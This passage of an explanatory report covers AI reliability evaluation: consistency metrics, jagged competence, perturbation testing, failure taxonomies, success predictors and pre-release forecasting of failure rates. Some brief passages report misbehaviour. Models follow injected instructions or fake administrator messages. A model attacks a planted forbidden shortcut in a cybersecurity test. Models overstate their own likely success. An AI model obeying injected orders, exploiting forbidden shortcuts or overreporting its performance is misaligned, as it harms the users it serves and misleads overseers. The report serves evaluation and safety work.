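Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from their scales. Across the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 on reliability, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and robustness is measured only against the agent's own performance. It is fairer to compare how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the failure rate fell by 48% and the reliability shortfall by about 40%, so reliability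 nearly kept pace. Between the two Gemini Pro models on GAIA, the failure rate halved, but the reliability shortfall shrank by only about a fifth. The tracker also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore convincing on GAIA's open-ended questions and much less so on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked ones that favoured their conclusion. They also discuss the objection that a sufficiently accurate model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will continue that way because they expect the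 step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their data can't test this expectation, since none of the agents is accurate enough to show how hard those later steps are.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. *DMAIC-Bench* offers a little evidence about later models. On its "C-stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it passed each task in either all three attempts or none. Claude Sonnet 5 was also fairly consistent on those tasks, but less so on the "A-go" tasks.

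## Where do strong models still fail, and is there a pattern?

In 2026, AI systems helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Yet several leading models miscounted the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. Both examples come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test that Google DeepMind built to measure such lapses.

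Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness." *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence as strong performance with failures on particular inputs. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and argues that a model's usefulness depends partly on whether users can find the holes.

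### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam has 544 simple prompts, of which 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Others involve small sums, everyday physics or instructions to avoid something. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same.

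Kelly and colleagues built a pilot set of 500 prompts from AI mistakes that had spread on social media and from other sources, then used it to derive 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects. They then wrote new seed prompts, each of which had to test a single ability, be easy for people to solve without special knowledge, and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail each seed at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In all, 321 seeds passed, and the finished exam covers 20 of the 23 abilities. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

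The main score, family pass^4, applies the pass^k idea to a whole family of prompts. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. If they scored every possible group of four attempts, one mistake in a family's 24 answers would cut its score from 1 to 1/3, because only five of the 15 groups for that prompt would be fully correct.

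The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Even the weakest model solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, so Kelly and colleagues describe the problem mainly as unreliability, not missing ability. This interpretation is less convincing for questions with few plausible answers, because a model that guesses at random between three, four and five mugs has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

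Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If every answer had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get 16 in a row right on about 70% of families. It actually did so on 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, where it fails far more often than 2.2% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the exam's wrong answers, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted objects. These shares partly reflect the choice of prompts, 58% of which include an image, but wrong answers were still about twice as common on prompts with images as on text-only prompts.

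### What extra reasoning changes

Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that a model can check a sum by working through it again, but if it misreads a picture, every later step starts from the wrong facts.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found a similar pattern on harder questions. It tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. The best, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the tasks correctly on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% compared with 59%. This shows that a long record of careful-looking checks is poor evidence that the final answer is right,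 though a comparison of two different models can't show how either would do with more or less inspection.

### Why the scores are not everyday failure rates

The calibration panel makes Humanity's First Exam much harder than a random selection of simple questions. Suppose researchers write 1,000 candidate questions. Every model on the panel answers 900 of them correctly 99.9% of the time and the other 100 correctly 80% of the time, so the average failure rate is 2.1%. The panel makes 20 attempts at each question, and the researchers keep the questions with at least one error. About 18 of the 900 easy questions survive, along with 99 of the 100 harder ones. The same models would fail 17% of the time if they answered the surviving questions again.

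The makeup of the panel may also affect the ranking. It contained two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, so a weakness specific to Google's or Anthropic's models had twice as many chances to get a question into the exam as one specific to OpenAI's. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, this would favour OpenAI, which took the top two places for single-attempt accuracy. The published scores don't show how large this effect is.

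A score below 100% doesn't by itself show that a model is less reliable than a person, because people also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but that they averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models. A person with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. This comparison is rough, because human mistakes are probably not random and the raters' figure appears to cover only the seeds.

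The exam is good evidence that none of the 18 models is reliable on every simple question. But the shop would need a sample of its own requests to find out how often an assistant fails in ordinary work.

### Where the holes might come from

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* traces some failures in small neural networks to their source. The researchers trained the networks on a task that requires an intermediate quantity. The networks learned to represent the parts of this quantity that the task needed more clearly than the rest. On natural inputs, their average error was less than one-thirtieth of the researchers' limit for success. But on specially constructed inputs, some of their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. They often misclassified values near the cutoffs between categories.

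This explains only part of the networks' failures, and researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a large model computes. But the experiment gives testers a reason to try inputs close to a dividing line, such as a refund request sent on the last day allowed, even if these are rare in normal use.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can look for such a line from outside by changing one feature of a prompt and keeping the rest fixed. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a lamp they bought for £40 with a discount code arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop sends its assistant several versions of this message, 100 times each. The results here are invented.

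| Change to the message | Correct refunds out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| New wording, same facts | 96 |
| A price of £43.17 instead of £40 | 95 |
| Three extra paragraphs about the delivery, with no amounts | 94 |
| One extra sentence saying that a friend paid £50 for the same lamp | 71 |

Chance could easily explain the differences between 94 and 97, but not the drop to 71. The tester can then vary the extra sentence in steps. The assistant gets 96 refunds right when the sentence says that the parcel came twelve days late, and 93 when it mentions a £15 lampshade. The assistant seems to go wrong when an irrelevant amount could be mistaken for the lamp's price.

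So far this finding covers only one lamp. The shop should repeat the comparison with many orders and try combinations of changes. A long message and a friend's price might cause errors only together, and a test that changes one feature at a time would miss those errors.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied this approach to 100 school mathematics problems. Six kinds of change left the correct answer the same: new wording, typing errors, different formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer text and conflicting instructions. A seventh made the problem unanswerable, so the model should have refused or pointed out the difficulty. Each kind had five levels. Automatic checks removed variants that had changed the problem by accident, leaving 4,473 tests.

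Golsefid defines a model's collapse point for each kind of change as the first level *k* at which:

accuracy at level *k* < 0.8 × accuracy on the unchanged problems

A model that solves 95% of the original problems therefore counts as having collapsed when its accuracy falls below 76%. Comparing each model with its own starting score avoids mistaking weakness for fragility.

The four models (o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini) collapsed on different kinds of problems. For example, gpt-4o-mini failed when the problem came with extra context, which gemini-2.5-flash handled well. But all four collapsed under conflicting instructions and did badly on problems with an impossible premise. They usually noticed when essential information was missing, but they tended to calculate an answer anyway when the premise was impossible. For the shop, an impossible premise would be a refund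 request for five lamps from a customer who bought three.

The result for conflicting instructions depends on what counts as correct. At the higher levels, the added text is an order to ignore the problem or a message presented as coming from an administrator. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct, but a model that follows a user's latest instruction isn't always wrong. The shop's case is clearer, because a customer who types "System: refund the full list price" has no authority to set the refund.

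### Old weaknesses and newer models

Some of the best-known evidence of jaggedness comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable text, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, still made mistakes on tasks that people find easy. They also gave plausible but wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided answering.

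Humanity's First Exam has eight related task families that require a model to manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore their meaning, and another thirteen that require it to follow instructions that go against what it would naturally output. Longer reasoning helped most on the text and symbolic tasks. The exam also supports Zhou and colleagues' point about easy tasks, since even Astra was unreliable on some of them. But because of how DeepMind selected the questions, the exam can't show whether such mistakes have become rarer since 2024.

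GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, has received closer scrutiny. They took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public benchmark, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. In a separate test, adding one irrelevant clause that seemed to matter reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

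Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that treats the 50 variants of a problem as related, with an extra term for the size of the numbers:

log(odds of a correct answer) = *a* + *b* × *V* + *c* × *γ* + *u*

Here *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, *γ* measures how large the problem's numbers are, and *u* is the difficulty of the original problem. If *b* is clearly negative, the model does worse on variants than the size of the numbers can explain. *γ* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the problem, with the values then centred around zero. For a problem with 12 and 30, the sum before centring is 1.08 + 1.48 = 2.56. Changing 30 to 300 raises it by 1.

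When the analysis did not account for large numbers, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied this. Accounting for large numbers made the change nonsignificant in half of the significant cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of four alternative prompt formats. The original test changed more than one feature at a time, so part of what looked like poor reasoning may have been trouble with longer arithmetic.

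However, a non-significant result doesn't show that a model was unaffected. There were only 100 original problems, so the test could have missed moderate declines. Długosz and colleagues also didn't test OpenAI's models or the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

Golsefid's study tested newer models on the same 100 problems, and the stronger ones coped well with new wording, typing errors and formatting. Irrelevant information can still cause trouble in longer tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested tool-using agents with noisy inputs. In most scenarios, models that reasoned at length before acting were less robust than models that did not. They often failed to filter out the noise and sometimes invented information that made it seem reasonable. Extra reasoning can therefore make a model worse at ignoring misleading details, even if it improves the model's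 arithmetic.

### Sorting failures into kinds

To use controlled variation, a tester must first guess which feature matters. A tester with thousands of wrong answers can also start from those answers and sort them by type. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates this sorting with language models.

ErrorMap first examines each wrong answer separately. A language model acting as judge receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps or facts a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer for each, and identifies the first major error, because later errors often follow from it. It then gives that error a short label, such as "confuses list price with price paid".

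A model then reads batches of these labels and proposes broader categories, revising them with each new batch. After a final review, it assigns every label to a category. ErrorMap can repeat the process within each category to create subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is a fixed set of 17 categories that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues produced in this way from 83 models and 35 datasets. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to build it from a sample of about a tenth of the failures, roughly 7,000. Logical reasoning errors were the most common. Answers that left out something the question required came second, ahead of calculation errors. They consider such omissions a neglected problem. The shop's assistant would make this error if it refunded the right amount but didn't send the return label the customer asked for.

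These frequencies depend on the choice of tests as much as on the models. ErrorAtlas draws on text, tables, medical tasks, code and tool calls, and none of its 17 categories is specifically about vision. Humanity's First Exam includes many pictures, and nearly three-quarters of the errors on it involve vision. Neither ranking shows which errors are most common in everyday use.

### When the categories are unreliable

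A percentage for each kind of error is a sound measurement only if different judges would sort the same failures the same way. In November 2026, Beesetty's *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* reported a taxonomy that failed this test.

Beesetty tested twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages to measure "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies an important part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected the answers, and software assigned each failure to the first category it matched, starting with collapse. In that order, collapse was the most common label for every model. But half of the 1,546 failures also showed signs of another category, usually "reasoning drift", in which a later step introduces an error that spreads. When Beesetty had the software check for drift first, drift became the most common label for eleven of the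 twelve models. Across all possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26% and 76% of failures.

He then asked native speakers to judge 179 of the answers, and measured their agreement with the inspector using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. κ was 0.93 for whether the answer was correct, but 0.09 for whether a wrong answer showed collapse.

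A second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first (κ = 0.66), so the category was not too vague to judge. The main problem was the instructions given to the inspector, Sonnet 5. When it received the same definition and example as the human judges, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The wording of a judge's prompt can therefore change a reported failure rate even when the models' answers stay the same.

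Some of the recorded failures came from faulty translations. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese versions left out a clause that the reference answer depended on. A model could solve the problem correctly as written and still not match the reference answer, and the inspector would record a reasoning failure. For this pair, the inspector reported collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere.

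Beesetty studied only one set of categories and eight problem structures, so his results don't show that ErrorAtlas is equally unreliable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested their own method and report that it is accurate and robust. Its rule of choosing the first major error is less arbitrary than a fixed order of checks, but the judge still has to identify that error correctly, and Beesetty cites earlier work showing that language models struggle to do so. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed no overlap between their 17 categories, but a wrong answer can still fit several categories even when their definitions are distinct.

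Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing models by type of failure: report how often the categories overlap, change the order in which the software tests for them, have independent judges label the same sample, and investigate any systematic disagreement. The shop could run all four on its wrong refunds in an afternoon. If staff can't agree whether the assistant "misread the policy" or "confused two prices", they can describe the failure by the request that triggers it. For example, they can count how often the assistant refunds the wrong amount when a message mentions a second price for the same lamp, without deciding what went wrong in the model's reasoning.

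## Can failure on a particular prompt be predicted?

The shop can learn which kinds of message cause trouble by counting wrong refunds. To prevent the next wrong refund, it needs an assessor, a separate predictor that judges each message in advance.

### Building an assessor

The shop first runs the assistant on many requests and marks each result as a success or a failure. It then describes every request by features, which are numbers that software can compute without seeing the assistant's answer. One feature, *P*, might be 1 if the message mentions a second price and 0 if it doesn't. Another, *T*, might be 1 if the customer writes on the last day allowed for a refund. Next, a program looks for the formula that best connects the features with the results. A common method, logistic regression, might produce:

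chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), with *s* = 3.5 − 2.6*P* − 1.5*T*

With these invented weights, a plain request has a 97% chance of success, one with a second price 71%, one on the last day 88%, and one with both 35%. Finally, the shop tests the formula on marked requests that it left out of training, because a formula can fit old results well and still predict new ones poorly.

Researchers mostly use embeddings rather than choosing such features by hand. An embedding is a long list of numbers that software computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three types of predictor, and trained each combination on each of 41 models. An assessor that works without the model's answer saves the user from paying for answers they would discard, and a persuasive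 wrong answer can't mislead it.

Most of the 492 assessors did little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Only a few came near an AUC of 0.7, which means ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People may not do much better, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants barely beat guessing when they predicted GPT-4's successes.

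### Rejecting doubtful requests

An imperfect assessor can still be useful if the shop sends staff the requests that the assessor rates least likely to succeed. In this invented example, the assistant would get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong if it answered them all. The table shows what happens as the shop raises the estimated chance of success it requires before letting the assistant answer.

| Minimum estimated chance of success | Requests the assistant handles | Wrong refunds | Error rate |
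|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 70% | 920 | 50 | 5.4% |
| 90% | 800 | 26 | 3.3% |
| 98% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

Plotting accuracy against the share of rejected requests gives an accuracy-rejection curve. If the shop accepts an error rate of up to 5%, the best of the four cut-offs is 90%, which lets the assistant handle 80% of requests. PredictaBoard calls this share the predictably valid region. Staff must then handle the other 200 requests, including 126 that the assistant would have got right. If the assessor only guessed, the error rate would stay at about 10% whatever the cut-off.

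Pacchiardi and colleagues rank pairs of models and assessors by the size of this region. Ranking by the assessor's accuracy alone would favor a model that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable. The best pairs did well when the acceptable error rate was 20%, partly because the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time. At 10% the region shrank sharply, and below 5% it almost disappeared. A shop that needs an error rate of 1% would have had to send nearly everything to staff.

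### Rating what a prompt demands

An embedding represents what a text is about, which may have little to do with its difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes prompts by their demands, using 18 rubrics. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level.

| Group | What the rubrics rate |
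|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences, applied sciences |
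| Other difficulties (2) | How unusual the task is, how long a competent person would need |

A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and the average correlation between their agreed ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86.

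Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions to measure their abilities. For natural-science knowledge, for example, they took the questions at each level on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. In its simplest form, the curve is:

chance of success at level *l* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*l* − *a*)))

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. If *k* were 1, the model would answer 79% of level-3 questions correctly and 33% of level-5 questions. Adding level-5 questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave its ability unchanged, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

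A tester can compare a model's profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new prompt. Suppose a refund message contains several irrelevant prices and requires level 4 ability in identifying relevant information. A model at level 2 on that scale will probably fail, however good its arithmetic is. Unlike embeddings, this comparison gives both a forecast and a reason for it.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a separate assessor for each model. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers for a prompt and estimates the model's chance of success. They report that using only six of the rubrics gave comparably good predictions.

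The spacing of the levels originally followed a rule of thumb. A follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), ties the levels to estimates of how many people in the world would answer each question correctly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

An assessor can do well on the kinds of question it was trained on and fail on others. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested theirs on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The second number in each cell is the calibration error, the average gap between the estimated chance of success and the actual success rate.

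| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUC 0.84, error 1.1 points | 0.81, 2.2 points | 0.75, 3.7 points |
| Embeddings | AUC 0.81, error 3.2 points | 0.74, 4.7 points | 0.48, 11.4 points |
| Trained Llama model | AUC 0.84, error 4.3 points | 0.79, 7.5 points | 0.69, 12.1 points |

These figures are from the preprint of March 2025. According to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and presents the method as working even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is close to the preprint's AUCs for the two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), so it may be an AUC rather than the share of predictions that were correct. On new benchmarks, the AUCs fell to 0.83 and 0.82.

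The familiar-task scores probably also overstate how well an assessor would work within a single kind of task. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard questions right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. An assessor that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones has an AUC of 0.80, but it can't tell which of the easy questions the model will get wrong. This may be why embeddings did so much better on a mixture of 63 tasks than in most of PredictaBoard's tests on MMLU-Pro. The shop's refund requests are all fairly similar, so failures on them would be harder to predict than failures across a mixture of tasks.

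On new benchmarks, every method lost accuracy. The assessor based on embeddings became useless, and for Llama-3.1-405B its AUC was 0.39, so it usually ranked a failure above a success. The demand ratings kept about 73% of their advantage over guessing, and the trained Llama model kept 56%. General scales therefore reduce the loss, but the benefit is much larger for some types of model than others. For the nine models that don't write out a chain of reasoning before answering, the demand ratings' AUC was on average 0.08 higher than the trained Llama model's. For the six reasoning models it was only 0.02 higher, and for OpenAI's o1 the two scores were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70.

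Today's leading models reason at length, so the comparison for o1 is more relevant to them than the overall average. For o1, demand ratings still have a clear advantage in calibration. On new benchmarks, their calibration error was 1.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the trained Llama model. This matters to a shop that sets a cut-off of 90%, because it needs the estimated chances to be roughly right.

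Zhou and colleagues suggest that the losses come mainly from gaps in the training questions, which covered some combinations of demands poorly and included too few very hard questions. They expect a broader set of questions to make predictions on new tasks as good as those on familiar ones, but they haven't yet shown this.

Choosing training tasks on the same subject isn't enough to predict failure. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked models to predict facts about individual cases from tables of data on subjects such as medicine and finance. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between tables, and the other 81% was between questions about the same table. Part of the variation between questions arose because some facts are hard for any method to predict. When they divided each AUC by that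 of a conventional program trained on the data, the share between tables rose to 53%.

The language of the prompt can also matter. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports that models succeeded most often in English and least often in Swahili and Telugu, and that differences between languages remained even for the best predictors.

### Asking the model, or measuring its surprise

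A customer with no marked answers could ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks, asking each model before it attempted the task. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rates. Claude was the only family in which newer versions were better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

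Models remain overconfident even after reviewing their work. In *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a study of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The models' average forecasts were 13 to 40 points too high, even though the instructions asked them to name the main risk. In the Princeton study, agents' stated confidence was also a weak guide to which tasks had failed.

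Ren and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were comparatively unreliable too. The models' predictions were more informative, since those closer to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate. But this worked best on tasks that the model already did well, so it is least useful on the tasks where users most need a warning.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, measured the surprise of the prompt's tokens, reasoning that an unusual phrase may lead the model to misread the prompt before it starts to answer. A language model can assign a probability *p* to each token in a text, and the token's surprise is −log₂ *p*. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprise of about 10. They used surprise and three related measures to train a predictor to detect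 errors on idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech.

The results don't yet support using surprise as a general warning signal. The tests covered seven open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. For that model, the predictor had F1 scores between 6 and 34 out of 100 on four of the five test sets, where simpler measures scored 0. F1 combines the share of errors a predictor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The predictor scored above 95 for some small models, but simpler measures often did equally well. If a model is wrong 98% of the time, a predictor that always raises an alarm scores 99.

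Mi and colleagues present the method as suitable for models behind an API, but it requires log probabilities for the prompt's own tokens. Many providers return only text, so some possible signals are unavailable.

| Signal | What the tester needs | Available with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings or demand ratings | Many marked answers from the model | Yes |
| Results on reference prompts | About 100 marked answers, plus many from older models | Yes |
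| The model's stated confidence | One extra question | Yes |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several answers to the same prompt | Yes |
| Surprise at the prompt | Log probabilities of the prompt's tokens | No |
| Activity inside the model | Access to the running model's internals | No |

Checking whether a model's answers agree takes more computation than the other text-based signals, because the model has to answer each prompt several times. It also misses systematic errors. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. Only the provider of a closed model could use such a signal, because customers don't have access to that activity.

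### After a model update

An assessor can also become outdated when the model changes, even if customers keep sending the same kinds of message. If the new version fails requests that the old one handled correctly, like the negative flips that Sheng and Lu found, the old assessor's training data will still count those requests as successes. To retrain it, the customer would normally have to mark thousands of new answers.

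Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid most of this work. They started with older models that had already answered thousands of questions, and chose about 100 of these as reference questions. They then trained one assessor for all the models, which takes as input the features of a question and a list of which reference questions a model answered correctly. A new model only has to answer the reference questions before the assessor can make predictions about it.

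In one test, a shared assessor was trained on results from older OpenAI models and applied to four versions of GPT-4. An assessor built for a single model needed that model's results on 26,270 questions, but on familiar kinds of question it was only slightly better than the shared assessor. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the methods generally did worse, and none was consistently best.

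Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested an assessor that pooled the older models' results and ignored the new model's answers. On familiar questions, the version that used 100 of the new model's answers almost always did as well or better. This is the study's closest evidence of what an outdated assessor loses, but the models it compared were quite different, and it didn't measure the effect of a small update. To use the method, the shop would also need several older models' results on refund requests, which it would probably have to produce itself.

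### Forecasting a score from a description

Some forecasts are possible before anyone has written the test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave models a written description of a benchmark and asked them to forecast its score. Their collection, EvalCast (earlier called PRECOG), pairs 2,290 descriptions with published results for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, drawn from 1,519 papers. The descriptions cover the task, the data and the scoring method, but leave out the benchmark's name and any results.

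The best forecaster, GPT-5, was off by about 15 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. Always forecasting the average score would have been off by 21 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 23 for those from 2025. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts and were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for always forecasting the average.

GPT-5 may have seen some of the published results during training. To reduce this problem, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was still 15 points, so memory alone probably doesn't explain its performance.

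An error of 15 points is too large for deciding whether an assistant may issue refunds, since the actual score could easily be 80% when the forecast is 95%. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking parts of the same benchmark by difficulty, especially when their actual scores were further apart. A team with limited time could use such a ranking to decide which tests to build first.

Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in GPT-5's forecasts of accuracy. In 35, it was unclear from the task what score random guessing would achieve, and another 27 involved several dependent steps. They also classified what went wrong in each forecast. 34 forecasts stayed too close to the score expected from guessing, 32 underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps, and 22 relied on the assumption that a generally capable model would be equally good at the task.

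People can easily underestimate how errors accumulate across steps. If the shop's assistant needs eight steps to complete a refund and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will complete only about 66% of refunds without a mistake.

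## Can the frequency of failures in real use be forecast before release?

Benchmark scores don't measure how often a behaviour will appear in public use, and before release there is no public use to sample. Developers have tried to estimate this frequency either by replaying conversations that people had with an older model or by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a small test.

### Why difficult prompts give the wrong rate

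OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. One of its tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the error rates on this test do not represent average traffic. Figures for GPT-5.4 from Williams and colleagues show how misleading these rates would be as estimates of failure rates in average traffic.

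| Behaviour | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. The rate in use also depends on how often people send each kind of request, which a set of difficult prompts does not measure.

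Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores into rates. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to three earlier models' scores and real rates, both on logarithmic scales, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. For non-violent crime, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate.

Difficult tests can also exaggerate the difference between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard cybersecurity tasks in which engineers had planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received only about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The results don't conflict, because the two tests cover different behaviours, but someone who had seen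 only the first would overestimate how much better Astra would behave in the second.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, starts from ordinary conversations. It works like this:

1. Software draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a model already in service. It keeps everything up to each message, including the old model's earlier answers.
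2. It removes the old model's next answer and everything after it.
3. The candidate model writes a new answer.
4. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model then checks every answer for each known behaviour, using fixed instructions.
5. The share of answers that show a behaviour becomes the forecast of its rate.
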